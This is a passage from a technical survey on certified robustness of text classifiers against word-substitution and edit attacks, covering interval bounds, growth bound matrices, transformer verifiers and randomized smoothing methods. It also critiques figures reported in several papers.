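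The advantage of interval training depends on the size of the perturbation set. When Huang and colleagues allowed up to three synonym replacements instead of typos, no sentence had more than 5,136 variants. Adversarial training then reached 76.8% accuracy under attack and 74.6% under exhaustive search, so the attack missed few errors. Interval training reached 76.5% under exhaustive search but lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 81.7%. For such a small set, an organisation may do better to train adversarially and check every variant. On news articles with up to two typos, the advantage was intermediate, with interval training reaching 87.1% under exhaustive search and adversarial training 81.6%.

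### Why intervals loosen with depth and recurrence

The error that intervals introduce by treating related neurons as independent can grow with every layer. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The next takes half the sum and half the difference of these, which gives back x₁ and x₂. (Adding suitable constants keeps the ReLUs in between from having any effect.) The true ranges are still −1 to 1, but the computed intervals now run from −2 to 2. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals would be 1,024 times as wide as the true ranges.

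Training can steer the weights away from such patterns, but the constraint is harder to meet in networks with more layers. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow convolutional networks and expected the bounds to be looser in deeper ones.

A recurrent network such as an LSTM applies the same layer once per word, so a review of 200 words acts like a network at least 200 layers deep. Consider a simplified memory cell that stores the value 1. At each word it computes

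new value = f × old value + (1 − f) × 1

where f is a gate between 0.8 and 1. The stored value stays at exactly 1. An LSTM uses separate gates for the old and the new content, and the intervals treat them as independent, one between 0.8 and 1 and the other between 0 and 0.2. The upper bound on the value is then 1.2 after one word, 1.4 after two and 21 after a hundred. If f could not exceed 0.6, the error would stop growing, but the cell would lose over 99% of its old content within ten words. The gate values that give an LSTM a long memory are also the ones that let the error build up.

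The IMDB results fit this explanation. With interval training, Jia and colleagues certified 63.0% of reviews for the LSTM, 68.9% for a simple network that averages the word vectors and 74.2% for the convolutional network. An LSTM can still have long memory and be certified. In a separate test, they trained an LSTM to report whether the first and last words of a sequence are the same, while an attacker may replace every word in between with any other word. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, though these had at most ten words and the training needed 50 ordinary passes before the intervals started to widen.

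### Growth bound matrices

Later methods try to avoid these costs by limiting how sensitive a network is to its inputs, instead of passing a box through its layers. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, call their version a growth bound matrix. It has one entry for every output Fᵢ and every input coordinate xⱼ, and each entry limits the corresponding slope:

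|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every input x in the domain

If each coordinate changes by δⱼ, the output can then change by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|

For a convolutional layer, each entry comes from the largest filter weight that can multiply that coordinate. The entries are also simple to compute for S4, a model that updates its memory with a linear formula. For LSTMs, computing them requires bounds on every gate and its slope. Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the sum of all the entries.

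This penalty does not depend on a list of synonyms and is fast to compute. On the IMDB data, one pass took 25 seconds for an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, compared with almost five minutes for interval training. The sum of the entries fell from 96.5 to 45.3. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training, at 89.6% for this LSTM and 90.2% for a convolutional network.

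Bouri and Saoud tested these two networks on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, where the task is to sort questions into ten topics. They ran three attacks on 1,000 random texts from each dataset. Under the genetic attack, accuracy on IMDB was 76.6% for the convolutional network and 77.8% for the LSTM, compared with the 76.0% and 67.8% they list for interval training. The largest gains came under the PSO attack, which searches for combinations of replacements. There the LSTM scored 84.3%, compared with 67.6% for interval training.

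Bouri and Saoud describe this 84.3% as certified robust accuracy, but it is attack accuracy, and they report no certified accuracy for any model. In principle, the matrix could be used to certify a text when the largest possible change in the scores is too small to alter the label, but there are two obstacles.

The growth bound matrix gives a loose bound for long texts because it adds up the effects of all the changed words. Suppose a filter takes one number per word and the network keeps only the highest result, as in the max pooling that these convolutional networks use. If the numbers for 100 words each change by up to 0.1, the highest result changes by at most 0.1, and interval arithmetic gives exactly this bound. But every entry of the growth bound matrix is 1, because any word might give the highest result, so the matrix gives a bound of 10.

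For the LSTM, Bouri and Saoud compute the matrix only for the last step in each reading direction. Earlier words affect that step through the stored values, so a certificate would need to bound how much substitutions can change those values. Computing that bound means working through all the earlier steps, where errors can build up as they do with intervals.

The appendix also contains a mistake that matters for computing certificates. It gives the largest single entry of the matrix as a limit on how much the outputs can change relative to the largest change in any input. The correct limit is the largest sum of the entries in a row. For the function x₁ + x₂, both entries are 1, but raising both inputs by 1 raises the output by 2.

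Two further experiments applied the new penalty to other kinds of model. S4, which had not been tested against these attacks before, kept an accuracy between 42.6% and 52.6% on IMDB, depending on the attack. A classifier built on BERT, a pre-trained transformer, scored 90.6% on 500 reviews under the TextFooler attack, up from 10.3% without a defence. This figure is also attack accuracy. BERT's weights stayed fixed and the penalty applied only to the layers on top, so the matrix does not limit how much a replaced word changes BERT's output.

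### Adding curvature

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the method to curvature, which is how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their smooth growth bound tensor limits the second derivatives:

|∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ| ≤ Tᵢⱼₖ for every input x in the domain

They add the sum of these entries to the training loss as a second penalty. The output can then change by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼ,ₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

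For a given network, this formula can never give a tighter bound than the older one, although the abstract describes the result as tighter certified robustness. The formula's first term is the older bound, which is already valid on its own, and the second term can only add to it.

Curvature would help if the first term used the slope at the actual input instead of the steepest slope anywhere. For example, if the input to tanh(x) is 2 and can change by up to 0.1, the growth bound is 0.1, because the steepest slope of tanh is 1. Adding the curvature term raises the bound to 0.104. Using the slope at x = 2, which is 0.07, together with the curvature term gives a bound of 0.011, close to the true maximum of 0.008. But this version would not be sound for the convolutional network in the paper, because the network's slopes can jump when a different part of the text gives the highest result in max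 pooling, and the second derivatives do not capture such jumps.

The penalty might still make networks more robust in practice, even if the bound is no tighter. Bouri and colleagues used the same two datasets, three attacks and two types of network. They report gains of up to 23.4 percentage points in "certified robust accuracy", the largest being under the PSO attack on the convolutional network for Yahoo! Answers, where accuracy rose from 67.3% with growth bound matrices to 90.7%. This is again accuracy under attack, and the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

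The 90.7% counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the network was right both before and after the attack on about 57% of all texts. The baseline figures are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which describes its 1,000 texts only as a random sample. If the older figures count all sampled texts, the comparison under the PSO attack changes as follows:

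| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy with both penalties | Under attack, of texts first classified correctly | Under attack, of all texts (estimate) | Growth bound matrices alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| LSTM, IMDB | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% |
| LSTM, Yahoo! | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 68.6% |

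On this reading, the curvature penalty made every network worse under all three attacks. The large reported gains would come from leaving out the texts the network already got wrong. Running both methods on the same texts with the same measure would settle the question.

The benefit also depends on the type of network. Bouri and colleagues note that a convolutional network with ReLUs and max pooling has zero curvature almost everywhere, so the penalty has nothing to reduce. They therefore used tanh instead of ReLU.

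### Comparing the newer figures with those from 2019

The 2025 and 2026 papers define the substitution set as a word's eight nearest neighbours in the GloVe space, up to a distance of 0.5. Jia and colleagues also allow eight neighbours, but take them from a counter-fitted space and filter them with a language model. The attacks in the newer papers draw their replacements from other sources. One uses WordNet, the genetic attack uses counter-fitted vectors, and PSO uses HowNet, a database that breaks words into basic units of meaning. A score under one of these attacks therefore covers a different substitution set from a 2019 certificate.

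For the convolutional network on IMDB, the closest comparison is under the genetic attack:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Genetic attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training, Jia and colleagues | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Growth bound matrices, Bouri and Saoud | 90.2% | 76.6% | not reported |
| Both penalties, Bouri and colleagues | 79.4% | 83.0% of texts first classified correctly | not reported |

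Training with growth bound matrices appears to match interval training against this attack while keeping about nine points more clean accuracy, so it is attractive where resistance to known attacks is enough. But the adversarially trained network in the typo test also scored well under attack, and its accuracy then fell by two thirds under exhaustive search. To check the newer networks, someone could run interval bounds or a tighter verifier on them after training, using the substitution sets from 2019. Networks with smaller slopes may well be easier to certify than ordinary ones, but neither paper reports such a test.

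## Bounding transformer text classifiers

The text classifiers that researchers certified with intervals in 2019 were convolutional networks, recurrent networks and small models with a single attention layer. A transformer stacks several attention layers, and its bounds loosen much faster. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verifier for such networks. It tries to prove that the label stays the same wherever one word's vector moves within a distance ε. The word's certified radius is the largest ε for which the proof succeeds.

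### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer represents a text by one vector per word. An attention layer turns each vector into three others, called the query, the key and the value, by taking weighted sums. For every pair of words i and j, it then computes

score(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) / √d

where d is the number of entries in a query. Softmax converts the scores for word i into weights, and the layer's output for word i is the average of all the values with these weights. The transformer adds this output to the word's old vector, normalises the result and passes it through a small ReLU network. The next layer repeats the process with the new vectors.

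A ReLU has a single input, so a verifier can enclose its graph between straight lines. Each attention score in a transformer is a sum of products in which both factors may vary, so the verifier must enclose each product's saddle-shaped graph between planes.

When one word in a 20-word review changes, only 39 of the 400 attention scores in the transformer's first layer involve that word, and only its score with itself multiplies two varying vectors. Each word's output is a weighted average of all 20 value vectors, so all 20 output vectors vary after the first layer. All 400 scores in the second layer therefore multiply two varying vectors.

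Bounding the softmax adds further error. Shi and colleagues bound the exponential of each score, then the sum of the exponentials, then the reciprocal of that sum, and finally the product of the reciprocal with each exponential. Each step makes the bounds looser and, as with intervals, the separate bounds don't enforce the constraint that the weights add up to 1.

Normalisation was so difficult to bound that they changed the network. The standard version subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides each result by the standard deviation of the entries. To bound the division, a verifier needs a lower bound on the standard deviation, which depends on the squared differences between the entries and their average. If a difference might be zero, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. When this happens for many entries, the lower bound on the standard deviation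 is close to zero and the upper bound on the quotient is very large, even if the entries can't all equal their average at once.

Shi and colleagues therefore trained transformers without the division. For a one-layer model that classifies Yelp reviews, accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.5%. The average certified radius rose from about 0.1% to 48% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label. Most later verifiers make the same change, so their certificates do not apply to a standard transformer.

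### Linear bounds for a product

Suppose x lies between l₁ and u₁, and y lies between l₂ and u₂. Neither x − l₁ nor y − l₂ can be negative, so their product can't be negative either:

(x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0

Multiplying this out gives a linear lower bound:

xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂

In the same way, (x − l₁)(u₂ − y) ≥ 0 gives a linear upper bound:

xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂

Shi and colleagues prove that no other planes have a smaller average gap to the product over the whole rectangle.

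These bounds are useful because the query and the key often depend on the same changed word. Let t be one number in that word's vector, between −1 and 1, and suppose x = 2 + t is an entry of the query and y = 2 − t is an entry of the key. Both lie between 1 and 3, so interval arithmetic puts their product between 1 and 9. The linear lower bound is

x + y − 1 = (2 + t) + (2 − t) − 1 = 3

and the upper bound is

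3x + y − 3 = 3(2 + t) + (2 − t) − 3 = 5 + 2t

which is at most 7. The product is really 4 − t², which lies between 3 and 4. The linear method thus narrows the range from [1, 9] to [3, 7], and its lower bound is exact because t cancels.

If x and y varied independently, the planes would give the same range as the intervals, 1 to 9. The planes can even give a looser bound than the intervals. When x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the lower plane is −x − y − 1, which falls to −3, although the product is never below −1.

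To bound a score, the verifier adds up the bounds for all its products. It can then carry linear bounds backward or forward through the network. A backward pass starts at the neuron being bounded and substitutes expressions from earlier layers, layer by layer. This lets many terms cancel, but in attention layers the pass has to track every pair of positions. A forward pass writes each bound directly as a function of the changed words' vectors, which is faster but gives looser bounds. Shi and colleagues work forward inside attention and backward elsewhere. On small Yelp models, this mixture certified an average radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds, compared with 0.947 in 140 seconds for backward passes alone and 0.599 in 12 seconds for forward passes alone.

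Their main experiments used transformers of width 256, meaning that each word's vector has 256 numbers. These are the average results for one changed word in ten Yelp sentences, using straight-line distance:

| Layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

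The last column comes from trying every word in the vocabulary. It hardly changes with depth, so the deeper models are probably about as robust as the shallow one to changes of a single word. The certified radius shrinks mainly because the bounds become looser.

### DeepT and shared noise symbols

A zonotope describes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which range from −1 to 1. Neurons can share symbols. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) used zonotopes to verify ordinary networks, and *Cert-RNN* applied them to recurrent ones.

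In the example above, the two entries become x = 2 + e₁ and y = 2 − e₁. Adding them gives exactly 4, because e₁ cancels, while intervals would give a range from 2 to 6. All weighted sums are exact in this sense. A nonlinear step usually needs a new symbol for its error. The product is 4 − e₁², and e₁² lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier can write it as 0.5 + 0.5e₂. This gives

xy = 3.5 − 0.5e₂

which has the correct range, 3 to 4. However, the zonotope no longer records that the product is largest when e₁ is zero, so later steps cannot use this connection.

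*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to attention in a verifier called DeepT. Ordinary noise symbols vary independently, which suits a box but not a ball, where the more one number changes, the less the others can. DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes can also limit the combined size of several symbols. Each nonlinear step can add symbols, so DeepT reduces their number from time to time to save computation.

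Bonaert and colleagues report average radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. The figures in *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) allow a rough comparison. GaLileo improves the linear bounds by treating softmax as a single function of all the scores. A word's weight rises with its own score and falls as the others rise, so the weight's extremes lie at known corners of the score ranges. GaLileo builds a plane from each of these corners and chooses the slope for each score separately, which avoids an exponential number of cases. The table gives the average radius for one word and the time needed to find it. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews.

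| Model | Original linear bounds | GaLileo | DeepT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 3 layers, width 128 | 0.137 in 6 s | 0.181 in 6 s | 0.194 in 24 s |
| Yelp, 6 layers, width 128 | 0.0056 in 27 s | 0.0081 in 22 s | 0.088 in 48 s |
| Yelp, 12 layers, width 128 | not reported | not reported | 0.025 in 112 s |
| SST, 12 layers, width 512 | 0.0090 in 71 s | 0.011 in 72 s | not reported |

At six layers, DeepT's radius is about 16 times that of the original method. Combining GaLileo's softmax bounds with zonotopes raised the radius on Yelp to 0.068 at 12 layers but lowered it to 0.078 at six layers.

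In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead describe DeepT as faster than the linear method of Shi and colleagues but no more precise. They may mean the purely backward version of that method, which is tighter and slower than the mixture that Zhang and colleagues tested.

### Refining the bounds with ReLUs

In May 2026, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, presented a way to tighten the linear bounds on products, called BuFFeT. It starts from the fact that each product has a second pair of planes, which fit the opposite side of the saddle. The two upper bounds are

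U₁ = u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂

U₂ = l₂x + u₁y − u₁l₂

and the two lower bounds are

L₁ = l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂

L₂ = u₂x + u₁y − u₁u₂

Shi and colleagues always use U₁ and L₁. At any point, the smaller of U₁ and U₂ is the better upper bound, but the minimum of two planes is not a plane. Carrying both planes for every product through the network would create exponentially many combinations.

Liu and colleagues rewrite the minimum with a ReLU:

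min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

If U₁ is the larger, the ReLU subtracts exactly the excess. Otherwise it subtracts nothing. The problem is now how to replace a ReLU with a linear function, which verifiers have done for years. For any α between 0 and 1, the line αz never lies above ReLU(z). Subtracting the line instead of the ReLU therefore gives a valid linear upper bound:

xy ≤ U₁ − α(U₁ − U₂) = (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂

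The same steps with max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁) give

xy ≥ (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂

Setting α = 0 gives the original bounds, and α = 1 gives the second pair. In the example with x = 2 + t and y = 2 − t, the upper planes are U₁ = 5 + 2t and U₂ = 5 − 2t. Each reaches 7, but their average is 5 for every t.

| Bounds on xy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 9 |
| α = 0, the original planes | 3 | 7 |
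| α = 1, the second pair | 3 | 7 |
| α = 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| True range | 3 | 4 |

The blend also fixes the case where the original plane was looser than an interval bound. For x and y between −1 and 1, the lower bound with α = 0.5 is −1 everywhere, which is the exact minimum of xy.

Huang, Wei and colleagues arrived at the same family of bounds without ReLUs, since any weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound. The ReLU form is useful because it connects the choice of α to existing methods, two of which Liu and colleagues adapt.

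The first is a fixed rule. If the input of the ReLU ranges from l to u, the rule sets α to 0 when |l| is larger than |u|, and to 1 when |u| is larger. But the formulas in the paper always give

u = (u₁ − l₁)(u₂ − l₂) and l = −u

so the two sizes are always equal and the rule cannot choose. In the example they are −4 and 4. The rule's results still differ from those of the original method, so the program must either compute the range in another way or have some way of breaking ties.

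The second method searches for good values of α during verification. It computes a lower bound m on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It adjusts every α by gradient descent to reduce log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and stops when m is positive. The certificate is sound wherever the search stops, because every α between 0 and 1 gives valid bounds. In one Yelp problem, the original method's lower bound on the margin was negative, so it could not prove robustness, but the search reached a positive bound after about 800 steps.

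### What the refinement gains and costs

Liu and colleagues tested transformers of width 512 with one, two, three and six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained model with four layers of width 312. They trained each separately on SST and Yelp, which gave ten models, and ran 140 tasks per model. Each task allowed one word to change, and they measured the distance by summing the absolute changes in the entries of that word's vector.

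The gains over the original linear bounds were negligible on SST and small on Yelp with one layer, but grew with depth. At six layers, the search certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, and the fixed rule up to 1.8 times. For TinyBERT, the certified radii were up to about 2.7 times as large. The fixed rule did worse than the original method in several tasks, and the search in only one. Starting the search from α = 0 and keeping the best result would prevent it from doing worse.

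Average running times per task on SST, with two graphics processors, were:

| Model | Original bounds | Fixed rule | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

The search takes 33 to 97 times as long as the original method across all ten models. On the six-layer SST model, one word takes about 16 minutes, so finding a radius for each word of a 20-word sentence would take over five hours.

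The largest gains are not typical. Huang, Wei and colleagues report that, on three-layer models of width 256, the same blend raised the average radius, measured in straight-line distance, from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp (9%) and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST (3%). The blend was still the best of three methods in 58 of the 60 Yelp cases. A single check at a fixed radius took up to 100 seconds with the blend, compared with up to 21 seconds with the original bounds.

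Liu and colleagues also measured the lower bound on the margin at a fixed radius for their three-layer SST model. The search improved the bound by 0.46% on average. A tighter bound on softmax from *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) improved it by 1.18%, and the two together improved it by 1.61%. These percentages depend on the radius, since a small radius leaves little error to remove, but they suggest that softmax is at least as large a source of error as the products at this depth.

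BuFFeT's experiments do not include DeepT. In Zhang and colleagues' six-layer Yelp test, using the same distance measure as Liu and colleagues, DeepT took 49 seconds and certified an average radius 11 times that of the original bounds. That model was only a quarter as wide as the one in BuFFeT's experiments, so the comparison is inconclusive, but DeepT may certify larger radii than BuFFeT in much less time.

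### From a radius to a claim about synonyms

A robustness certificate covers replacing a word with a synonym if the synonym's vector lies within the certified radius of the original word's vector and the rest of the text stays the same. Checking this requires measuring the distance between the two vectors, using the same embedding and distance measure as the certificate. A synonym outside the radius may or may not change the classifier's prediction.

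Suppose two synonyms lie at distances of 0.1 and 0.4. Shi and colleagues' average certified radius for their one-layer Yelp model, 0.483, would cover both. The two-layer radius of 0.149 would cover only the nearer one, and the three-layer radius of 0.072 would cover neither. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this part of the embedding gap and suggest using their verifier on boxes around meaningful words.

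When only one word can change, a certificate adds little, because running the classifier on each synonym, without altering the normalisation, shows whether the prediction changes. Verification becomes worthwhile when many words can change together.

The certified radius shrinks as more words change. For a three-layer SST model of width 128, Zhang and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.337 for one word. When they let the most sensitive words of each sentence change together, the average fell to 0.149 for two words, 0.073 for three and 0.047 for five. Part of the drop from one word to two comes from choosing the most sensitive words.

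DeepT can start from each word's synonyms instead of a radius. Bonaert and colleagues used it to certify texts against every combination of synonym substitutions, and they report a high success rate on long sequences. They estimate that checking each combination individually would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long, so these texts must have had far fewer variants than the 10³¹ of a typical IMDB review.

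### The size limit

The largest text transformer certified in these experiments is Zhang and colleagues' model, which has 12 layers and a width of 512. Its feed-forward layers have only 128 hidden neurons, so it has roughly 14 million parameters, excluding word vectors. BERT's base version, from 2018, has the same number of layers but about 85 million parameters, also excluding word vectors. Developers do not publish the sizes of most leading language models in use in 2026, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 70,000 times as many as Zhang and colleagues' model.

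The certified models also have a different architecture from most large language models. They are encoders, which read a whole text and assign a label, while most large language models are decoders, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) addresses verification for decoders, but only those with one layer.

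Huang, Wei and colleagues note that exact verification methods cannot yet handle a transformer the size of BERT. Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which transformers contain, so exact verification of transformers in general is at least as hard. This result does not show how much difficulty attention adds. Liu and colleagues mention an exact method for transformers that replace softmax with a simpler function called sparsemax, but describe it as less scalable than approximate bounds.

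Approximate bounds avoid the exponential search. According to Huang, Wei and colleagues, the time needed to compute theirs grows with the square of the number of neurons. Loose bounds are a more immediate limit than running time. On SST models of width 512, the original linear method took 6.5 seconds per word with three layers and a still practical 71 seconds with 12. But the average radius fell from 0.219 to 0.009, which is probably too small to reach another word.

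More recent work has run into the same problem in much smaller models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), passing a zonotope through each layer of a four-layer transformer of width 32 failed in every multi-layer test. The paper's alternative approximates all the earlier layers with one linear function and estimates the error from 30 altered inputs. An input outside that sample could have a larger error, so the result is not a strict proof. For larger text models, the main alternative is randomized smoothing, whose certificates hold only at a stated confidence level.

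## Certifying larger text models by random substitution and masking

Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of a text, avoids the problem of loose bounds because it needs only a classifier's answers, not its weights. If an attacker changes a few words, the random copies of the new text still largely overlap with those of the original, so the vote can shift only by a limited amount. That limit depends on how the copies are altered, not on the classifier's size or design.

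### A masking example

The simplest alteration is masking, which replaces words with a blank symbol. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) applied the idea to images by hiding random pixels. For text, suppose a classifier labels 20-word reviews as positive or negative. Each copy of a review shows four words chosen at random and masks the other 16. Let p be the share of all possible copies of a given review that the classifier labels positive.

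An attacker who changes d words affects only the copies in which at least one of them is visible. Their share is

Δ(d) = 1 − C(20 − d, 4) / C(20, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. In the worst case, all the affected copies switch from positive to negative. The positive share is then still at least p − Δ(d), and positive keeps its majority if this is above one half.

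| Words changed | Share of copies affected | Positive share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | above 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.37 | above 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.51 | no share is enough |

This text has only 4,845 possible copies, so a computer could run the classifier on all of them and find p exactly. A 200-word review with 40 visible words has about 10⁴² possible copies, so a computer can only estimate p from a sample.

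The Clopper-Pearson interval gives a lower bound on p from a sample count. Suppose 950 of 1,000 random copies get the label "positive". The lower bound is the value of p at which a count of 950 or more would occur with probability α, the accepted chance of error. For m votes out of n, it is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters m and n − m + 1. With α = 0.05, the bound for this example is 0.937. After two word changes, the positive share is at least 0.937 − 0.368 = 0.569, so the prediction is certified against changes to any two words. A stricter α of 0.001 lowers the bound to about 0.92, which is still enough to certify two changes.

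Three changes cannot be certified even if the vote is unanimous, because more than half of the copies would show a changed word. Showing only two of the 20 words would make it possible to certify up to five changes if p were above 0.95, but the classifier would have to judge each review from two words. If the copies show half of the words or more, one change can affect at least half of the votes, so no certificate is possible.

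### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), the first method of this kind for text, substitutes words instead of masking them. It gives each word a list of up to 100 nearby words and builds each copy of the text by picking a random entry from every word's list. The attacker may replace all the words at once, but only with synonyms from a narrower list.

The certificate depends on how much a word's list overlaps with its synonym's list. Suppose the two lists share 90 of their 100 entries. If an attacker replaces three such words, the copies of the old and new texts overlap by 0.9³ = 0.729, so each label's vote share can shift by at most 0.271. In general, the largest shift is 1 minus the product of the smallest overlaps for the replaced words. The winning label is safe if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice this shift. Ye and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone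 cannot give a tighter limit.

Replacing a hundred words with an overlap of 0.99 each would allow a shift of 0.63, which is too large for any certificate. SAFER can still certify long reviews because many words belong to small groups. If a word, its synonyms, their synonyms and so on total no more than 100, they all have the same list, so exchanging one for another has no effect on the vote.

SAFER certified 87.35% of 1,250 IMDB reviews for a classifier built on BERT, using 5,000 copies per review and allowing a 1% chance of error. BERT is much larger than any transformer that researchers have certified with linear bounds or zonotopes. For a convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16% of reviews, compared with 79.74% for interval training with the same synonyms. On Amazon reviews with five possible ratings, the figures were only 24.92% for SAFER and 14.00% for interval training.

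Longer lists make the vote more stable but the copies less faithful to the text. With 20 entries per list, the convolutional network classified 88.47% of reviews correctly, and SAFER certified 65.58%. With 1,000 entries, accuracy fell to 67.54%, while the certified share barely changed, at 65.13%.

### Random masking

SAFER's guarantee covers only the synonyms that its user anticipated. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction with RanMASK, first released in 2021. RanMASK masks random words as in the example above, so its certificate covers any replacement of up to d words, including misspellings.

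RanMASK also uses a tighter condition:

p − βΔ(d) > ½

Here β is the share of the affected copies that originally voted for the winning label, since only those votes can be lost. The condition is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues replace β with p after finding the two to be very close when the changed positions are random, but an attacker would choose the positions that do the most damage.

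For example, suppose two words in the 20-word review are so favourable that the classifier labels every copy showing either of them positive. These make up 37% of the copies. The classifier labels 73% of the remaining copies positive, so the total positive vote is 83%. With β = 0.83, the formula gives 0.83 − 0.83 × 0.37 = 0.52, so RanMASK would certify two changes. But if the attacker replaces those two words with unfavourable ones, all the copies that show them can turn negative, and the positive vote falls to 46%. The true β for these words is 1, and with that value RanMASK would correctly not certify two changes.

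The published radii also appear to be one word too high. Zeng and colleagues report that RanMASK certified more than half of the texts for up to five changed words on AG News, a set of news articles, and up to two on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. They also report a median of one word on SST-2 with only 20% of the words masked. At that rate, each word is visible in about 80% of the copies, so p − pΔ(1) is at most about 0.2, far below one half. The printed algorithm tests zero changes, then one, then two, and returns the first number that fails instead of the last that passes. The corrected medians would probably be four words on AG News and one on SST-2, and these would still rely on the shortcut for β. *MaskPure* (2024), a later method that uses a similar estimate, has a median of one word on AG News with 10% of the words masked, which this bound cannot support either.

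Masking costs accuracy, and the cost depends on the task:

| Share of words masked | Accuracy on AG News | Accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 49.6% |

Many words in a news article point to its topic, so a few visible ones are often enough to identify it. But the sentiment of a short sentence may depend on a single word such as "love". With 90% of the words masked, that word is missing from nine copies in ten, and the classifier does no better than chance.

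*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents. For classifiers, deleting words often works better than masking them. *CERT-ED*, which deletes words, outperformed RanMASK on word substitutions in four of five datasets.

### Reordering, insertion and texts of different lengths

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of noise for each of four kinds of edit. For synonym substitution, it puts close synonyms in the copies more often than distant ones. For reordering, it shuffles words within groups. For deletion, it blanks out words at random, and for insertion, it adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors. For both deletion and insertion, it also shuffles the whole text. If every order is equally likely after shuffling, the original order cannot affect the vote.

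Text-CRS used 100,000 copies per text and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. For BERT on IMDB at the lowest noise level, its certified accuracy was 89.6% for synonyms, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion. SAFER certified 86.4% for synonyms in the same test, and Text-CRS did better than SAFER in 17 of 18 combinations of dataset, model and noise level. These percentages include texts certified at any radius, however small, and certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows.

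The guarantee for insertions is also hard to translate into words. If the two leading labels have shares p₁ and p₂, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the word vectors may move by a total distance of up to

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An inserted word is covered only if its vector is close enough to the one it displaces at the end of the text, which is usually padding. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, say that certificates of this kind typically do not cover edits of any size.

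AdaptDel deletes words at random, and deletes a larger share from longer texts because they can usually lose more. For instance, if the average text has 200 words and AdaptDel deletes 90% of them, about 20 remain. From a 400-word text, it deletes 95%, which again leaves about 20.

This requires a new proof because an attacker who inserts or deletes words changes the text's length, which changes the deletion rate. Copies that both the original and the altered text can produce therefore no longer appear equally often. AdaptDel's bound accounts for both rates, and its program checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given total. Compared with CERT-ED and RanMASK, AdaptDel increased the average certified radius by more than 50% and lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by at most two percentage points.

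### CluCERT

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply smoothing to large language models that users can reach only through an interface. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The program selects random positions in the shortened text and replaces the words there with synonyms, mostly from WordNet. It makes 1,000 such copies.
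3. A BERT model converts each copy into a vector. The program groups similar vectors into clusters and discards all the copies outside the largest one.
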